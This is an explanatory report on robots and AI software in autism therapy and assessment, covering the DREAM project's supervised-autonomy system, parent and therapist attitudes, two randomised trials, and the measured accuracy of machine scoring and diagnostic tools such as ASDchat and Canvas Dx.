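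Of the arguments for keeping judgement with people, fear for jobs has the least to do with the quality of an assessment. Some of the parents Richardson and Coeckelbergh interviewed suspected that services favour technology because it needs fewer resources. A participant in Sweden imagined an adult patient complaining that the clinic was only trying to save money. But in 2017 the DREAM ethics team expected robot therapy to cost more than ordinary therapy, because it required equipment and an extra person to control the robot.

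There is also little sign that therapists are short of work. The same team tried repeatedly to interview speech and language therapists in England, but none took part. Some did not reply and others were too busy. A shortage of therapists could still tempt a health service to buy software instead of training more staff, so therapists have some reason to fear for their jobs. But that fear has no bearing on whether the software's scores are right.

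### The DREAM survey

The DREAM project put some of these questions to a much larger group. It sought parents and therapists in Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and England, recruiting through social media, blogs, autism organisations and lists of people involved in its earlier research. Respondents watched a one-minute video about social robots and then judged statements, mostly about whether particular uses of robots were ethically acceptable. The researchers analysed answers from 394 of the 416 participants.

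| Use of the robot | Response |
|---|---|
| Therapy for autistic children | 85% found it acceptable |
| Monitoring progress and helping in diagnosis | 84% found it acceptable |
| Recording and storing information about the child | 78% found it acceptable |
| Replacing therapists in teaching skills | 44% opposed it |

If 44% of respondents opposed replacing therapists with robots and 84% accepted robots that monitor progress and help in diagnosis, then at least 28% (44 + 84 − 100) held both views. That is nearly two thirds of those who opposed replacement. Richardson and Coeckelbergh suggest that people see therapy as a human activity in which robots may take part, though not as therapists. Many respondents also preferred a robot that a person supervises and operates remotely to a fully automated one.

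The monitoring statement can be read in several ways. It covered both progress and diagnosis, so a respondent who welcomed a chart of the child's scores but disliked any role for robots in diagnosis had to give one answer for both. A robot might "help" by playing a game while a clinician watches, or by calculating the probability that a child is autistic. "Monitor" could mean counting successful waves or deciding that the child has learned to wave. Respondents could also consider a use of robots ethically acceptable without trusting it. The 84% figure therefore shows support for some use of robots in assessment, but not who respondents thought should draw the conclusions.

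The sample is a bigger problem for judging what practitioners think. Only 17% of respondents were therapists or teachers of autistic children, and 23% were parents of autistic children. About 60% belonged to neither group. The 84% who endorsed monitoring could in theory include almost no therapists or teachers. The 44% figure has the same weakness, because it may be higher or lower among the people a robot would replace.

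Members of the DREAM team compared the views of parents, therapists and other respondents on three scales, which covered the use of robots in therapy, human-like interaction and non-human appearance. Parents were open to robots in therapy, but slightly less so than people with no involvement in autism. The researchers thought this might reflect parents' greater responsibility for the child, or a fear that robots would isolate children. On the other two scales, all the groups gave similar answers. The comparison shows no deep division between practitioners and the public, but none of the scales measured attitudes to assessment separately. Young, highly educated and female respondents were also overrepresented.

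Attitudes to robots may depend on how much time people have to think about them. In February 2017, the ethics team invited about ten people to a discussion in Leicester. They included a parent of autistic children, students, academics and other members of the public. After four short presentations, they were more worried about robots than the parents the team had interviewed earlier had been. They asked who would have access to the children's data, objected that users might not know about a hidden operator, and felt that the public had little say in whether health services adopt robots. With such a small and varied group, it is hard to tell whether the discussion changed their minds or they were more sceptical to begin with.

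Practitioners' views on robot assessment are therefore mixed. The survey recorded opposition to robots that replace therapists as teachers, but most of its respondents were not practitioners. The smaller studies heard from practitioners directly, and many welcomed help with recording. They could also imagine a robot that notices when a child needs a prompt, which is a simple form of live assessment. They wanted to keep the choice of goals and the final say on what the records mean. These smaller studies offer almost no evidence of what practitioners think about robots diagnosing autism.

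### What parents want to decide

Parents whose children have worked with a robot tend to speak well of it. In *Adherence and acceptability of a robot-assisted Pivotal Response Treatment protocol for children*, parents of autistic children aged 3 to 8 rated the robot's added value at 84.8 out of 100 on average. Lower ratings were associated with inflexible behaviour by the robot. Almost all the parents interviewed for *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* considered the sessions a worthwhile complement to traditional therapy, though one mother said that her daughter had been frightened at the first meeting and still was. These parents were judging the therapy, and a parent who is glad her child enjoys it may still not want the robot to report on what the child can do.

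Parents also have reasons to be impatient with human judgement. Richardson and Coeckelbergh spoke to four parents in Romania whose children were receiving robot therapy and eight parents of autistic children in England. All had found it difficult to get help, and parents described waiting years for a diagnosis. One said specialists had already told her that her son was autistic, but that she could not get support until someone put it in writing. Leaving the decision to clinicians meant a long wait for her, and she might have welcomed a faster test even if a machine had carried out part of it.

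Another mother said she and her husband began to suspect that their daughter was deaf when she was about eighteen months old, because she did not respond when people spoke or came into the room. Ordinary hearing tests were inconclusive, since a child who ignores a sound looks much like a child who cannot hear it. Eventually a hospital measured her brain's response to sound while she slept and found that her hearing was good, which observation had not been able to establish. The family then received no follow-up, because the hearing service had finished with them and the child was considered too young for the next step. The measurement was useful, but the parents still needed someone to take responsibility for what came next.

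A project in the United States has looked more closely at which decisions parents want to keep. Ventsias (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, describes Arty, a four-legged robot that researchers there and at George Washington University are developing to help autistic children cope when things do not go as expected. The idea came partly from a parent who had been encouraged to disrupt a familiar routine now and then so that the child could practise managing frustration. This made the parent both the cause of the frustration and the one who had to soothe it. If a robot caused the disruption, the parent could concentrate on helping.

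The researchers designed the activities over 14 months and dozens of meetings with one family, which has two children, one of them autistic. A clinical psychologist also took part. A game in which the child and Arty competed to find a hidden object looked suitable at first, but the psychologist's feedback suggested that it gave the child little chance to practise adapting to change. A better main activity then came from a parent, who mentioned that the family already built obstacle courses at home.

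In the obstacle course, the children told Arty where to go and researchers carried out the commands with a controller, occasionally making the robot do something unexpected. The children sometimes noticed that adults were influencing it and became frustrated with them rather than with Arty. The team began to consider less conspicuous controls and to ask how much Arty should do by itself. Hidden controls are open to the Leicester group's objection to operators whom users do not know about, while more autonomy means that software determines when and how far to upset a child.

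Arty can already detect some facial cues associated with emotion, and in a demonstration it lay down in response to signs of sadness. Ventsias does not report any objection to this, but caregivers did not want AI to determine by itself how much frustration to introduce, because the right amount depends on the child and changes from day to day. A camera might correctly detect that a child is upset, but it would not show whether he is close to solving the problem and should carry on, or whether he slept badly and has had enough.

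These discussions led the team towards a hybrid arrangement, in which Arty performs selected activities and parents keep control of the important decisions. The researchers have not yet measured whether Arty helps children become more flexible. One family's preferences may not be typical, so the next group, about a dozen autistic children aged 6 to 8 and their parents, may want to divide control differently.

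## The case for letting the robot propose and the therapist decide

Arty's designers arrived at shared control by talking to one family. DREAM, the European project that ran the survey on robots in therapy, had already built a much more elaborate shared-control system for clinics. Its engineers and psychotherapists developed the system between 2014 and 2019, using a NAO robot to teach imitation, joint attention and turn-taking under a therapist's supervision.

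Supervised autonomy seems to combine the software's continuous monitoring with the therapist's understanding of the child. But the therapist may have the final say only over the robot's next action, in which case the software still assesses the child.

### From the cameras to a score

In DREAM's clinical trial, the child sat at a table fitted with three colour cameras and two Kinects, cameras that also measure distance. Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020) report in *The DREAM Dataset* that the equipment took readings 25 times a second. The child wore no sensors, because autistic children are often sensitive to unfamiliar clothing and devices.

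The software found the child's face in the images and used the angle of the head and the position of the irises to estimate where the child was looking. It also tracked the movement of the upper-body joints to recognise actions such as waving or putting both hands on the head. Other programs followed the toys on the table, distinguished the child's voice from the therapist's, and tried to identify emotions from facial expressions.

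The system turned these readings into judgements in two stages. First, *classifiers*, programs that sort data into categories, identified what the child was doing. The engineers trained them on recordings of children with robots, in which therapists had labelled the children's behaviour. At each moment, the classifiers gave every behaviour on their list a probability, for example 0.7 for a wave and 0.2 for reaching towards the robot.

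The second stage combined these probabilities with the history of the session to estimate the child's engagement, motivation and performance. Engagement and motivation are live readings, and performance on a single attempt is a trial score. The engineers relied heavily on therapists at this stage too, because therapists know how such sessions usually go.

Human judgement therefore shaped the system before any session began, as it did in Zagreb. DREAM had the better source in one respect, since its therapists labelled recorded behaviour, whereas the Zagreb clinicians estimated frequencies from experience. Neither method guarantees that the software will correctly interpret the movements of a child who moves differently from those in the recordings.

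### The script sets the pass mark

After recognising a wave, the software still had to determine whether a wave was the right response. For this it used the therapist's script, a list of steps for the robot and the child. According to DREAM's *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019), a step could include the action expected from the child and the time allowed for it, and the software used both to evaluate performance. The boy might have five seconds to wave, for example.

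Whoever writes the script therefore writes the scoring rule. This gives people real control over assessment, and the engineers made it usable by building a graphical tool that let therapists create and change scripts without programming. A therapist who knew that the boy needed longer to respond could give him ten seconds. She would have to anticipate the problem, though, because a script only covers what someone thought of beforehand.

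The clinical trial used twelve scripts. Three covered imitation, moving from familiar ways of playing with objects such as a toy car, to everyday gestures such as waving goodbye, to gestures with no meaning. Three covered joint attention. At the easiest level the robot looked at a picture, pointed to it and said "look", and at the hardest it only looked. The other six covered three turn-taking games at two levels each, which the child and the robot played on a large touchscreen between them.

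A child had three attempts at each exercise. After each attempt, the robot praised him or told him to try again, and if he failed the third, the therapist beside him helped. Once he reached the maximum performance at one level, he moved up to the next. A run of trial scores therefore served as a small judgement of his progress, and a repeated scoring error could hold him back. Billing and colleagues do not say whether a person confirmed each move to a new level.

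### The proposal and the veto

Another part of the software chose the robot's next action, which was normally the next step in the script. Sometimes that would be a poor choice, such as starting another exercise when the child has turned away and the robot should regain his attention first. In the version the project completed, the therapist had to select such a corrective action herself. The engineers hoped the robot would eventually learn to suggest it.

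The proposed action appeared on a supervisor's screen, with the steps of the script on the left and alternatives on the right. The supervisor could have the robot carry out the proposal immediately or choose a different action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the proposal after a delay.

This default is practical because praise has to be prompt, and a supervisor who had to approve every correct proposal would be almost as busy as a teleoperator. But an action that goes ahead does not show that she agreed with it, because she may have been watching something else.

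The robot did some things without proposing them to the therapist first. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* describes separate layers for blinking, small gestures and reactions to touch, which the therapist could switch on or off for a particular child. For example, she might not want the robot to react negatively when a child pushed it.

In the trial, one therapist sat at the side of the table and a second, the supervisor, sat behind the child, where she could presumably see a raised arm more easily than a glance. Sessions in the comparison group also had two adults, a therapist at the side and a person who took the robot's place opposite the child. HealthDay (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that such technology can reduce the human workload of traditional therapy. The trial's staffing does not show a reduction, because the robot took over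 one adult's role but the session still needed two adults.

### How the robot learns from corrections

A supervisor who has to make the same correction every day will soon find the system tiresome. DREAM's engineers therefore developed a learning method called SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. It repeats the following steps:

1. The software records the current state, which includes the robot, the child and their surroundings.
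2. It proposes the action that its experience so far suggests for that state.
3. It waits for the therapist.
4. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal. If she chooses another action, the robot does that instead.
5. The software uses her response to update its link between states and actions, then returns to the first step.

The engineers tried several ways of doing the update. One was a version of *nearest neighbours*, which looks for the most similar situation in memory. In its basic form, the rule is:

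proposal(s) = a_k, where k is the value of i that makes d(s, s_i) smallest

Here s is the current state, s_i is a state stored earlier, a_i is the action that was right for it, and d measures how different two states are. If the boy is looking at NAO four seconds after the cue and the right action in the closest stored state was praise, the robot proposes praise. One extension let the supervisor mark which features of the situation had mattered for her choice, so that the robot would not base its proposals on irrelevant details, such as the position of a toy.

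The engineers required that every action be therapeutically correct, that the robot adapt to different children and to changes in the same child, and that the therapist's workload be low. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from rewards, fails the first requirement because the machine has to make mistakes to learn. Even if a therapist supplies the rewards, she can criticise an action only after the child has experienced it. Training the robot on a batch of teleoperated sessions avoids these mistakes, but the robot stops learning when the training ends. With SPARC, the therapist can correct an action before the robot carries it out, and the robot continues to learn.

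DREAM's engineers wrote that letting a supervisor replace the robot's proposals "ensures that the right action is always executed". That is true only if the supervisor recognises every wrong proposal and replaces it in time, and the engineers listed the assumption of a perfect supervisor among SPARC's limits. In early tests, supervisors intervened less often and felt less burdened when the robot learned, but the tests used another robot in place of the child.

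SPARC poses a further difficulty for assessment because it learns which action to take, not whether the software has scored the child correctly. Suppose the therapist keeps overriding the software's response to the boy's low wave and makes NAO praise him. After a few corrections, the robot may propose praise whenever he waves low. The therapist then has no reason to intervene, yet the software may still be recording each wave as a failure. The robot's wrong response was the only visible sign of that error, and learning would have removed it.

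The software could not safely infer the right score from her correction either. She may have chosen praise because she saw the child wave properly, or because he had failed and needed encouragement. To learn how the child did as well as which action she preferred, the system would have to ask her why she chose praise.

None of this affected the children in the trial, because SPARC was not part of the core system. Billing and colleagues kept the robot's responses fixed so that every child in the robot group would receive the same treatment. The trial therefore tested supervised autonomy without learning.

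### Whether the therapist could correct the score

Members of the project describe the supervisor's role differently. Mazel and Matu write that the operator, a trained psychologist, "corrects if necessary the interpretations made by the decision sub-system", which suggests that she could correct the software's interpretation of the child's behaviour. Billing and colleagues describe a narrower role, in which the supervisor monitored the automatic interpretation of the child's behaviour and adjusted the robot's responses.

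The engineers' specification of the supervisor's screen supports the narrower account. The screen received the software's proposed action and its estimates of the child's behaviour and performance. It sent back the action the supervisor selected, her commands and the child's identity. The specification lists no separate channel for a corrected score. Her commands could conceivably have included one, but the engineers describe her corrections only as choices of action.

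Mazel and Matu also write that the decision software learned from the operator during sessions, whereas the robot in the trial did not learn. They may have been describing the system the project intended to build, or they may have used "interpretations" loosely to mean the software's decisions about how the robot should respond.

A therapist could have corrected the reading after the session. The classifiers produced annotations like those a therapist normally makes while watching a recording, and therapists could verify them and measure agreement with their own. This would be a good safeguard if someone did it for every child, but the engineers described it as a possibility rather than a routine step.

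On the available evidence, DREAM's supervisor could veto a robot action that resulted from a misreading, but had no documented way to correct the misreading itself during the session. This matters most for trial scores, because the system was also designed to keep a file on each child, containing earlier diagnostic information and the child's performance with the robot and with the therapist. The screen displayed this file during sessions, so the therapist could later see an uncorrected score as part of the child's history.

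The trial left diagnosis to people. According to its registry entry, Veeva's *the efficacy of robot enhanced therapy for children with autism spectrum disorders*, each child needed a psychiatrist's diagnosis to enter, confirmed by an ADOS score in the clinical range. The project began work on a diagnostic tool that would use its classifiers, including the continuous scale that Bartlett and colleagues proposed, but the trial did not depend on it.

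In DREAM, humans controlled only part of assessment. Therapists wrote the scoring rules and clinicians made the diagnoses, but the software applied the rules to each attempt. The supervisor could more easily stop an inaccurate score from affecting the child immediately than keep it out of the child's record.

### What four therapists thought of the system

The project interviewed four therapists by email after they had used the system for an average of six months. They received a picture of the screen as a reminder, answered open questions and filled in a short questionnaire on a five-point scale.

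| Quality | Average score out of 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4.1 | 4.0–4.1 |
| Satisfying | 3.6 | 2.4–4.0 |
| Easy to use | 4.2 | 4.2–4.4 |
| Easy to learn | 3.8 | 2.0–5.0 |

They found the automatic detection of behaviour useful because it could reduce their workload, and they considered the system safe. They also asked for more accurate recognition, less technical complexity and a simpler screen.

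Four people cannot represent therapists in general, and these four had been working with the project's own system. Their request for better recognition is still informative, because they had watched the software assess children for months and knew its errors in a way that respondents to the DREAM survey could not. They could have rated the system highly for usefulness even if it made frequent errors, as long as the errors were easy to notice and quick to override. The questionnaire measured the system's convenience, and a therapist can find a system convenient without agreeing with its scores.

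### DREAM Lite gives the work back to people

Few clinics or schools could install a table with five cameras and the computers to run it. Mazel and Matu add that someone had to calibrate the camera positions and that the installation was likely to be unfamiliar to a child. For use outside the laboratory, they developed DREAM Lite, which removed all sensors outside the robot and had one person act as both therapist and operator.

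In DREAM Lite, the therapist sits close to the child and controls NAO with a tablet. The applications run on Ask NAO, an existing tablet interface for the robot, and cover the same three skills as the clinical system. In one Ask NAO arrangement, the carer's tablet has a control panel, and the child's tablet responds only to what NAO sends. The carer can collect the child's answers and send encouragement while the robot continues the activity. A tap on a picture is much easier for software to record correctly than a wave, which it has to interpret from a camera image.

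Mazel and Matu write that removing the sensors "greatly reduced the decision-making capabilities of the robot". The therapist now had to see for herself whether the child had waved. This makes DREAM Lite closer to teleoperation than to the supervised autonomy of the clinical system, even though the robot still performs the exercises.

To test it, Mazel and Matu recruited 68 children aged 3 to 10 from ten educational institutions in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. They randomly assigned the children to start robot therapy or to wait two weeks for it while continuing their usual schooling. The first and last of the programme's five sessions were assessments, which left only three therapy sessions of about half an hour each.

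An outside observer marked every attempt as good or bad on a standard form. The researchers also filmed the sessions, and an experienced supervisor reviewed the marks. This took more human labour than the clinical system was meant to need, but every score in the trial had two human checks.

| Task | DREAM in the clinic | DREAM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the child during the session | Software, with a supervisor watching | Therapist |
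| Choosing the robot's next action | Software proposes, supervisor can replace | Therapist, using a tablet |
| Scoring each attempt | Software, using the script's rule | Outside observer, reviewed by a supervisor |
| Measuring change over the programme | ADOS and tests of the three skills | ADOS-2 and tests of the three skills |

Mazel and Matu removed the sensors because they did not think the full set-up was feasible elsewhere, and they did not indicate that therapists had objected to machine scoring. Even so, when the project adapted its system for ordinary institutions, it kept the robot and its exercises but dropped most of the automatic assessment.

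### The two trials

The main results come from two randomised trials that David, Baxter and colleagues report in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (*Science Robotics*, December 2025). The first included 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years, who attended 12 sessions in a clinic. The second included 63 children with an average age of 5.9 years, who attended five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools or homes. In both trials, robot-assisted therapy and standard treatment had equivalent outcomes.

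Children in the first trial were also significantly more engaged with the robot. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the trial measured engagement by smiling and eye contact. A child who smiles more may find therapy more pleasant, which has some value in itself, especially when treatment takes many hours. But more smiling and eye contact don't show that the children learned more, and the equivalent outcomes suggest that on average they did not.

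The clinic trial appears to be the one that Billing and colleagues describe in detail. They count eight treatment sessions with an assessment before and after, so the total of 12 probably includes separate assessment visits. The programme was hard to complete. Of the 70 children they randomised, 61 continued beyond the initial assessment, and 41 of those finished all eight treatment sessions and the final assessment.

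Billing and colleagues report that the main outcome was the change in each child's ADOS score, which is a human judgement. They do not identify who did the coding or say whether the coders knew which treatment a child had received. The registry describes the trial as single-blind, which can mean that either the families or the assessors did not know the treatment. It was probably the assessors, since a family would almost certainly notice a robot.

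Before and after the programme, the children also took tests of imitation, joint attention and turn-taking without feedback or help. Billing and colleagues write that the sensor data supported the assessment of progress in both groups, but this does not make clear how much software, as opposed to people, contributed to the test scores.

The portable trial closely resembles the study of DREAM Lite. Both had five sessions and a simple set-up for use outside the clinic, and Mazel and Matu co-wrote the 2025 paper. However, Mazel and Matu planned to compare robot therapy with a waiting period, while the 2025 paper compares it with standard treatment. If the trial used DREAM Lite, a therapist controlled the robot by tablet, and people scored the attempts. Either way, Euractiv's *Roboți folosiți în terapie* reports that a human therapist supervised the robot-assisted therapy, and that David regards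 the technology as a tool for keeping children involved, not as a substitute for the psychotherapist.

According to The Star, the children in the second trial imitated better when they faced a robot than when they faced a person. This supports the American pathologist's doubt that success with a robot would carry over to people. Mazel and Matu's plan allowed for this by testing the three skills with a human partner before and after the programme.

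### Why equal outcomes do not validate the scores

The trials compared how much children improved under two treatments. Even if children do as well with the robot as with a therapist, that doesn't show that the software assessed them about as well as a therapist would. To test the software's scores, researchers would need a different experiment that compares them with human scores for the same attempts.

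The supervisor is the main reason why the one result cannot stand in for the other. Let e be the share of attempts that the software misreads, and c the share of those misreadings that the supervisor catches before the robot responds. If she never overrides a correct response, the share of attempts after which the child receives the wrong feedback is:

wrong feedback = e × (1 − c)

Suppose one system misreads 30% of attempts and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors, while another misreads 5% and its less attentive supervisor catches 40%. A child using either system receives wrong feedback on 3% of attempts (0.30 × 0.10 and 0.05 × 0.60). These figures are invented, but they show that two children could receive wrong feedback equally often from software of very different quality. If an override leaves the score unchanged, the first child's record would be wrong on 30% of attempts and the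 second child's on 5%.

A good result could thus reflect good supervision. Supervised autonomy would then have succeeded as a way of delivering therapy, because its purpose is to make imperfect software safe to use. That would also be a reason not to treat the result as grounds for removing the supervisor.

Therapy may also work despite a fair number of scoring errors. The robot demonstrates the same gesture whether or not it scored the last attempt correctly, and the therapist at the table helps after a third failure. A child could learn to wave even if the robot sometimes asks him to repeat a correct attempt. Errors matter more in a record of his ability, since each wrong mark changes it.

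DREAM's earlier work shows that a robot can match a therapist without assessing anything. In the project's first phase, a person secretly controlled NAO in sessions with 11 autistic children aged three to five. Most did about as well at joint attention with the robot as with a human partner, and the robot sessions seemed at least as good for turn-taking. The group was very small and the results for imitation were less encouraging, but software could not have been responsible for the similar outcomes. If the portable trial used DREAM Lite, it is a second, larger example.

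The trials also lacked a group of children who received no therapy, as the researchers cautioned, according to The Star. Children in both groups may have improved partly because they were a few weeks older and had taken the test before, which would make the outcomes similar however well the robot had judged each attempt. The ADOS has only a few codes for each item, so it may also be too coarse to show small differences after eight sessions.

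The dataset the project released in 2020 cannot settle the matter either. It covers 61 children, 3,121 recorded sessions and 306 hours of therapy, and Billing and colleagues believed it was the largest of its kind. Outside researchers can study each child's upper-body movement, head position and gaze, together with the initial ADOS scores. The project left out video and sound to protect the children's identities. It also left out the children's performance during therapy, which it was not yet able to publish, and their facial expressions, which the software could not detect reliably enough. Outside researchers therefore have neither the children's therapy scores nor the recordings needed to check them.

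## How well machines read autistic children

The DREAM trials did not establish whether software scores a child as a therapist would. Other researchers have compared machine and human assessments directly, but rarely with a robot present. Their results differ so much between live readings, trial scores and diagnoses that no single accuracy figure could describe all three.

Most of these studies report *sensitivity* and *specificity*. Sensitivity is the share of real cases a machine detects, for example the share of waves it marks as waves. Specificity is the share of non-cases it rejects. When a program gives a score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

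### Live readings of attention and mood

Early results were modest. DREAM's software classified facial expressions correctly 63.71% of the time. In *Personalized machine learning for robot perception of affect and engagement in autism therapy* (2018), Rudovic, Lee and colleagues estimated how engaged autistic children from Japan and Serbia were with a robot. They fitted their model to each child because children differ widely in how they show engagement. Both projects predate today's multimodal models, which process video, sound and text together.

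Differences between children still make them hard for machines to read. Shrestha, Dympep and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, used recordings of seven autistic children aged 3 to 7 who played space-themed maths games with a tabletop robot at home for a month. Human annotators had already labelled every video frame, counting a child as engaged when listening to or responding to the robot, using the tablet, or asking someone in the room for help. The researchers trained programs to reproduce these labels from audio clips of up to a second. The three best programs had AUCs between 0.594 and 0.610, only slightly better than chance (0.5).

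Plain accuracy would have made the programs look better. For one child, the best program was right about 74% of the time when it used the child's own voice. But the annotators had labelled about 86% of those clips as engaged, so a program that always answered "engaged" would have been right more often. The programs did poorly at detecting when a child had stopped being engaged, which is mainly what a therapist needs to know.

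A machine can also base its reading of a child on someone else's voice. For two of the seven children, the parent's voice predicted the child's engagement better than the child's own voice did. Some parents prompted their children constantly while others stayed in the background, which may explain the difference. A program that relies on a parent's voice might work well enough in that home, but its readings could change if another adult sat in.

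Systems that also use cameras may do better than these figures, which are based on sound alone, but it is hard to tell what a movement means. In *How Neurotypical and Autistic Children Interact Nonverbally with Anthropomorphic Agents* (Zhang, Burkanova and colleagues, 2026), 14 children aged 7 to 12, ten of them autistic, interacted without speech with characters on a television screen. One autistic child rapidly flapped one hand throughout. A researcher with expertise in autism thought the child might be testing whether the character would respond. But an organiser of the camp where the study took place pointed out that the child sometimes held both hands together, perhaps to suppress the flapping.

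If two adults who know about autism interpret the same movement differently, there is no agreed answer to check the software against. Software also cannot treat repetition alone as a sign of autism, because one of the non-autistic children kept repeating a gesture that looked like peering through a telescope, and the researchers could not determine its purpose.

On this evidence, a therapist should not rely on software to detect when an autistic child has lost interest or had enough. However, the recent studies are small, and neither tested a current multimodal model on video from a robot session.

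### Trial scores from home videos

Software has an easier task when it can examine a whole clip for a defined behaviour. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) tested Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro on this kind of task. Clinicians had rated 30 features of children's behaviour in home videos, including imitation, joint attention and expressive language, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers trained the model on 400 of these videos and tested it on 99 others, which showed 49 autistic and 50 non-autistic children. No robot took part, and a typical video lasted about a minute and a half.

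The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which treats a score of 1 instead of 2 as a smaller error than a score of 0 instead of 3. Training raised the model's average kappa from 0.40 to 0.56. The title calls the scoring "clinician-grade", but the average is just below 0.60, which the researchers give as the conventional threshold for substantial agreement. The calculation covers only behaviours that both the model and the clinician classed as possible to judge from the clip.

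Agreement varied widely between behaviours. Kappa reached 0.78 for expressive language, 0.76 for responsiveness when nobody calls the child's name and 0.71 for imitation. Agreement on nodding and shaking the head got slightly worse with training, and the model still had difficulty with behaviour that rarely appears in such short clips, such as self-injury.

The imitation result is an encouraging sign that software could score the boy's wave. But the model rated imitation once for the whole clip, whereas a robot has to judge each attempt within seconds to praise him promptly. Still, a robot session has a fixed camera and a known target gesture, which should make scoring easier than it is with a parent's phone video.

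Honarmand and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model coming to follow clinicians' scoring conventions. Its kappa therefore cannot reveal mistakes that the model shares with the clinicians.

Software now agrees with clinicians on clearly visible behaviour well enough to be useful for a first count. It is still far from accurate enough for a record that nobody checks, because even moderate errors can misrepresent a child's progress.

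### How scoring errors distort progress

Suppose software scores 20 attempts at a wave, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. These figures are invented. If the boy truly succeeds T times, the software will on average record this many successes:

recorded successes = 0.85 × T + 0.20 × (20 − T)

The first part counts the real successes the software detects, and the second counts the failures it wrongly records as successes. If the boy succeeds 10 times, the software records 8.5 + 2.0 = 10.5 successes. The total is close to 10 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

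A month later he succeeds 14 times, and the software records 11.9 + 1.2 = 13.1 successes. His real gain of 4 appears in the record as 2.6. Each additional success raises the recorded total by only 0.65, because the software misses some successes and counts some failures as successes.

These are averages, and chance makes any single comparison less reliable. If the errors are independent, the record will show no gain, or even a loss, in about one in five such comparisons. A therapist who looked only at those two sessions might conclude that the boy had stopped learning.

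A second child might wave with a low hand and a stiff wrist. If the software detects only 60% of this child's successes and its specificity is still 0.80, it would record 14 true successes as 8.4 + 1.2 = 9.6. This is below the first child's original 10.5, even though the second child succeeded four more times. More sessions would reduce the effect of chance but not this error, so the wrong ranking would look more certain.

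A therapist could correct the record if she knew how accurate the software was for that child:

true successes = (recorded successes − 20 × (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second child this gives (9.6 − 4) / 0.40 = 14, which is correct. But if she used the first child's sensitivity of 0.85, she would get (9.6 − 4) / 0.65, or about 8.6, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. To find the software's sensitivity for a particular child, someone has to score a sample of that child's attempts by hand. An accuracy figure averaged over a group cannot replace this check, particularly when the children move very differently from one another, as autistic children often do.

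### Diagnosis from video

Honarmand and colleagues also asked their model directly whether each child was autistic. It correctly identified 31 of the 49 autistic children, a sensitivity of 63.3%, and wrongly identified 10 of the other 50 as autistic, a specificity of 80%. Overall, it was right for 71.7% of the children, while clinicians' verdicts from the same videos were right for 69.7%. The clips may be too short to give anyone enough information. A separate statistical program that combined the model's 30 ratings was right for 76.8%.

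About half the children in this test were autistic, so the results make the model look more useful for screening than it would be. Honarmand and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 31 children in the United States is autistic. At that rate, about 32 of every 1,000 children would be autistic. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity would find about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 194 other children, so only about one in ten flagged children would be autistic.

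*A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample. Its system, ASDchat, analyses a 5- to 10-minute recording of a child playing and talking with an adult, again without a robot. The 1,035 participants, aged 3 to 18, came from 27 sites in China. Of these, 350 were autistic, 370 were typically developing, and 315 had other conditions, such as intellectual disability, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder or hearing impairment.

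ASDchat separated autistic from typically developing participants with an AUC of 0.953, but its AUC for separating autistic participants from those with other conditions was only 0.719. The second figure matters more to a clinic, where most children arrive because somebody has already noticed a difficulty. A parent who fears that her child is deaf, for example, needs to know whether the difficulty comes from autism or hearing loss.

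The study also supports the idea that cameras are more informative than microphones. ASDchat's AUC was 0.948 with video alone and 0.593 with sound alone. The sound-only result is close to what Shrestha and colleagues achieved with the same set of sound measurements, though for a different judgement. When Chen and colleagues replaced ASDchat's underlying model with one from the previous generation, the AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.860, so results from older models may understate what software can do now.

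ASDchat cites behaviour in the recording as evidence for its conclusion and gives the time it occurred, so that a clinician can check. On 100 test recordings, its hallucination rate, which reflects citations of evidence the recording did not support, was 11.1%. It scored 52.9% for locating behaviour at the right time, so a clinician would often have to search for the behaviour herself. A version without training on evidence had a hallucination rate of 66.3% and a timing score of 9.6%.

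### Canvas Dx and EarliPoint

Machine diagnosis has entered clinical practice as an aid to clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised some products to help them diagnose autism in young children, including Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, neither of which is a robot.

Canvas Dx is an autism diagnostic device for children aged 18 to 72 months. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) describes its three sources of information. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two home videos. Analysts, who must have at least a master's degree and five years' experience with autistic children, then answer 28 or 33 questions about the videos. Finally, a clinician observes the child and answers 13 to 15 questions. An algorithm, which does not analyze the videos itself, combines the answers and gives a result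 of autistic, not autistic or undetermined.

*Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, describes the main study of Canvas Dx, in which 29% of the 425 children were autistic. In that study, 80.8% of the children with a positive result were autistic and 98.3% of those with a negative result were not. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* gives the device's sensitivity as 98%. These figures leave out children for whom the device reached no decision. Such cases are common. In later data on 254 children, the device reached a decision for only 63.0%.

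Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tested Canvas Dx on 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. It gave a definite result for 22 children and an inconclusive one for 6 (21.4%). Among those 22, its result matched the specialist's diagnosis for 16 of the 17 autistic children, a sensitivity of 94.1%, and for 4 of the 5 non-autistic children, a specificity of 80%. With only 5 children in that group, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

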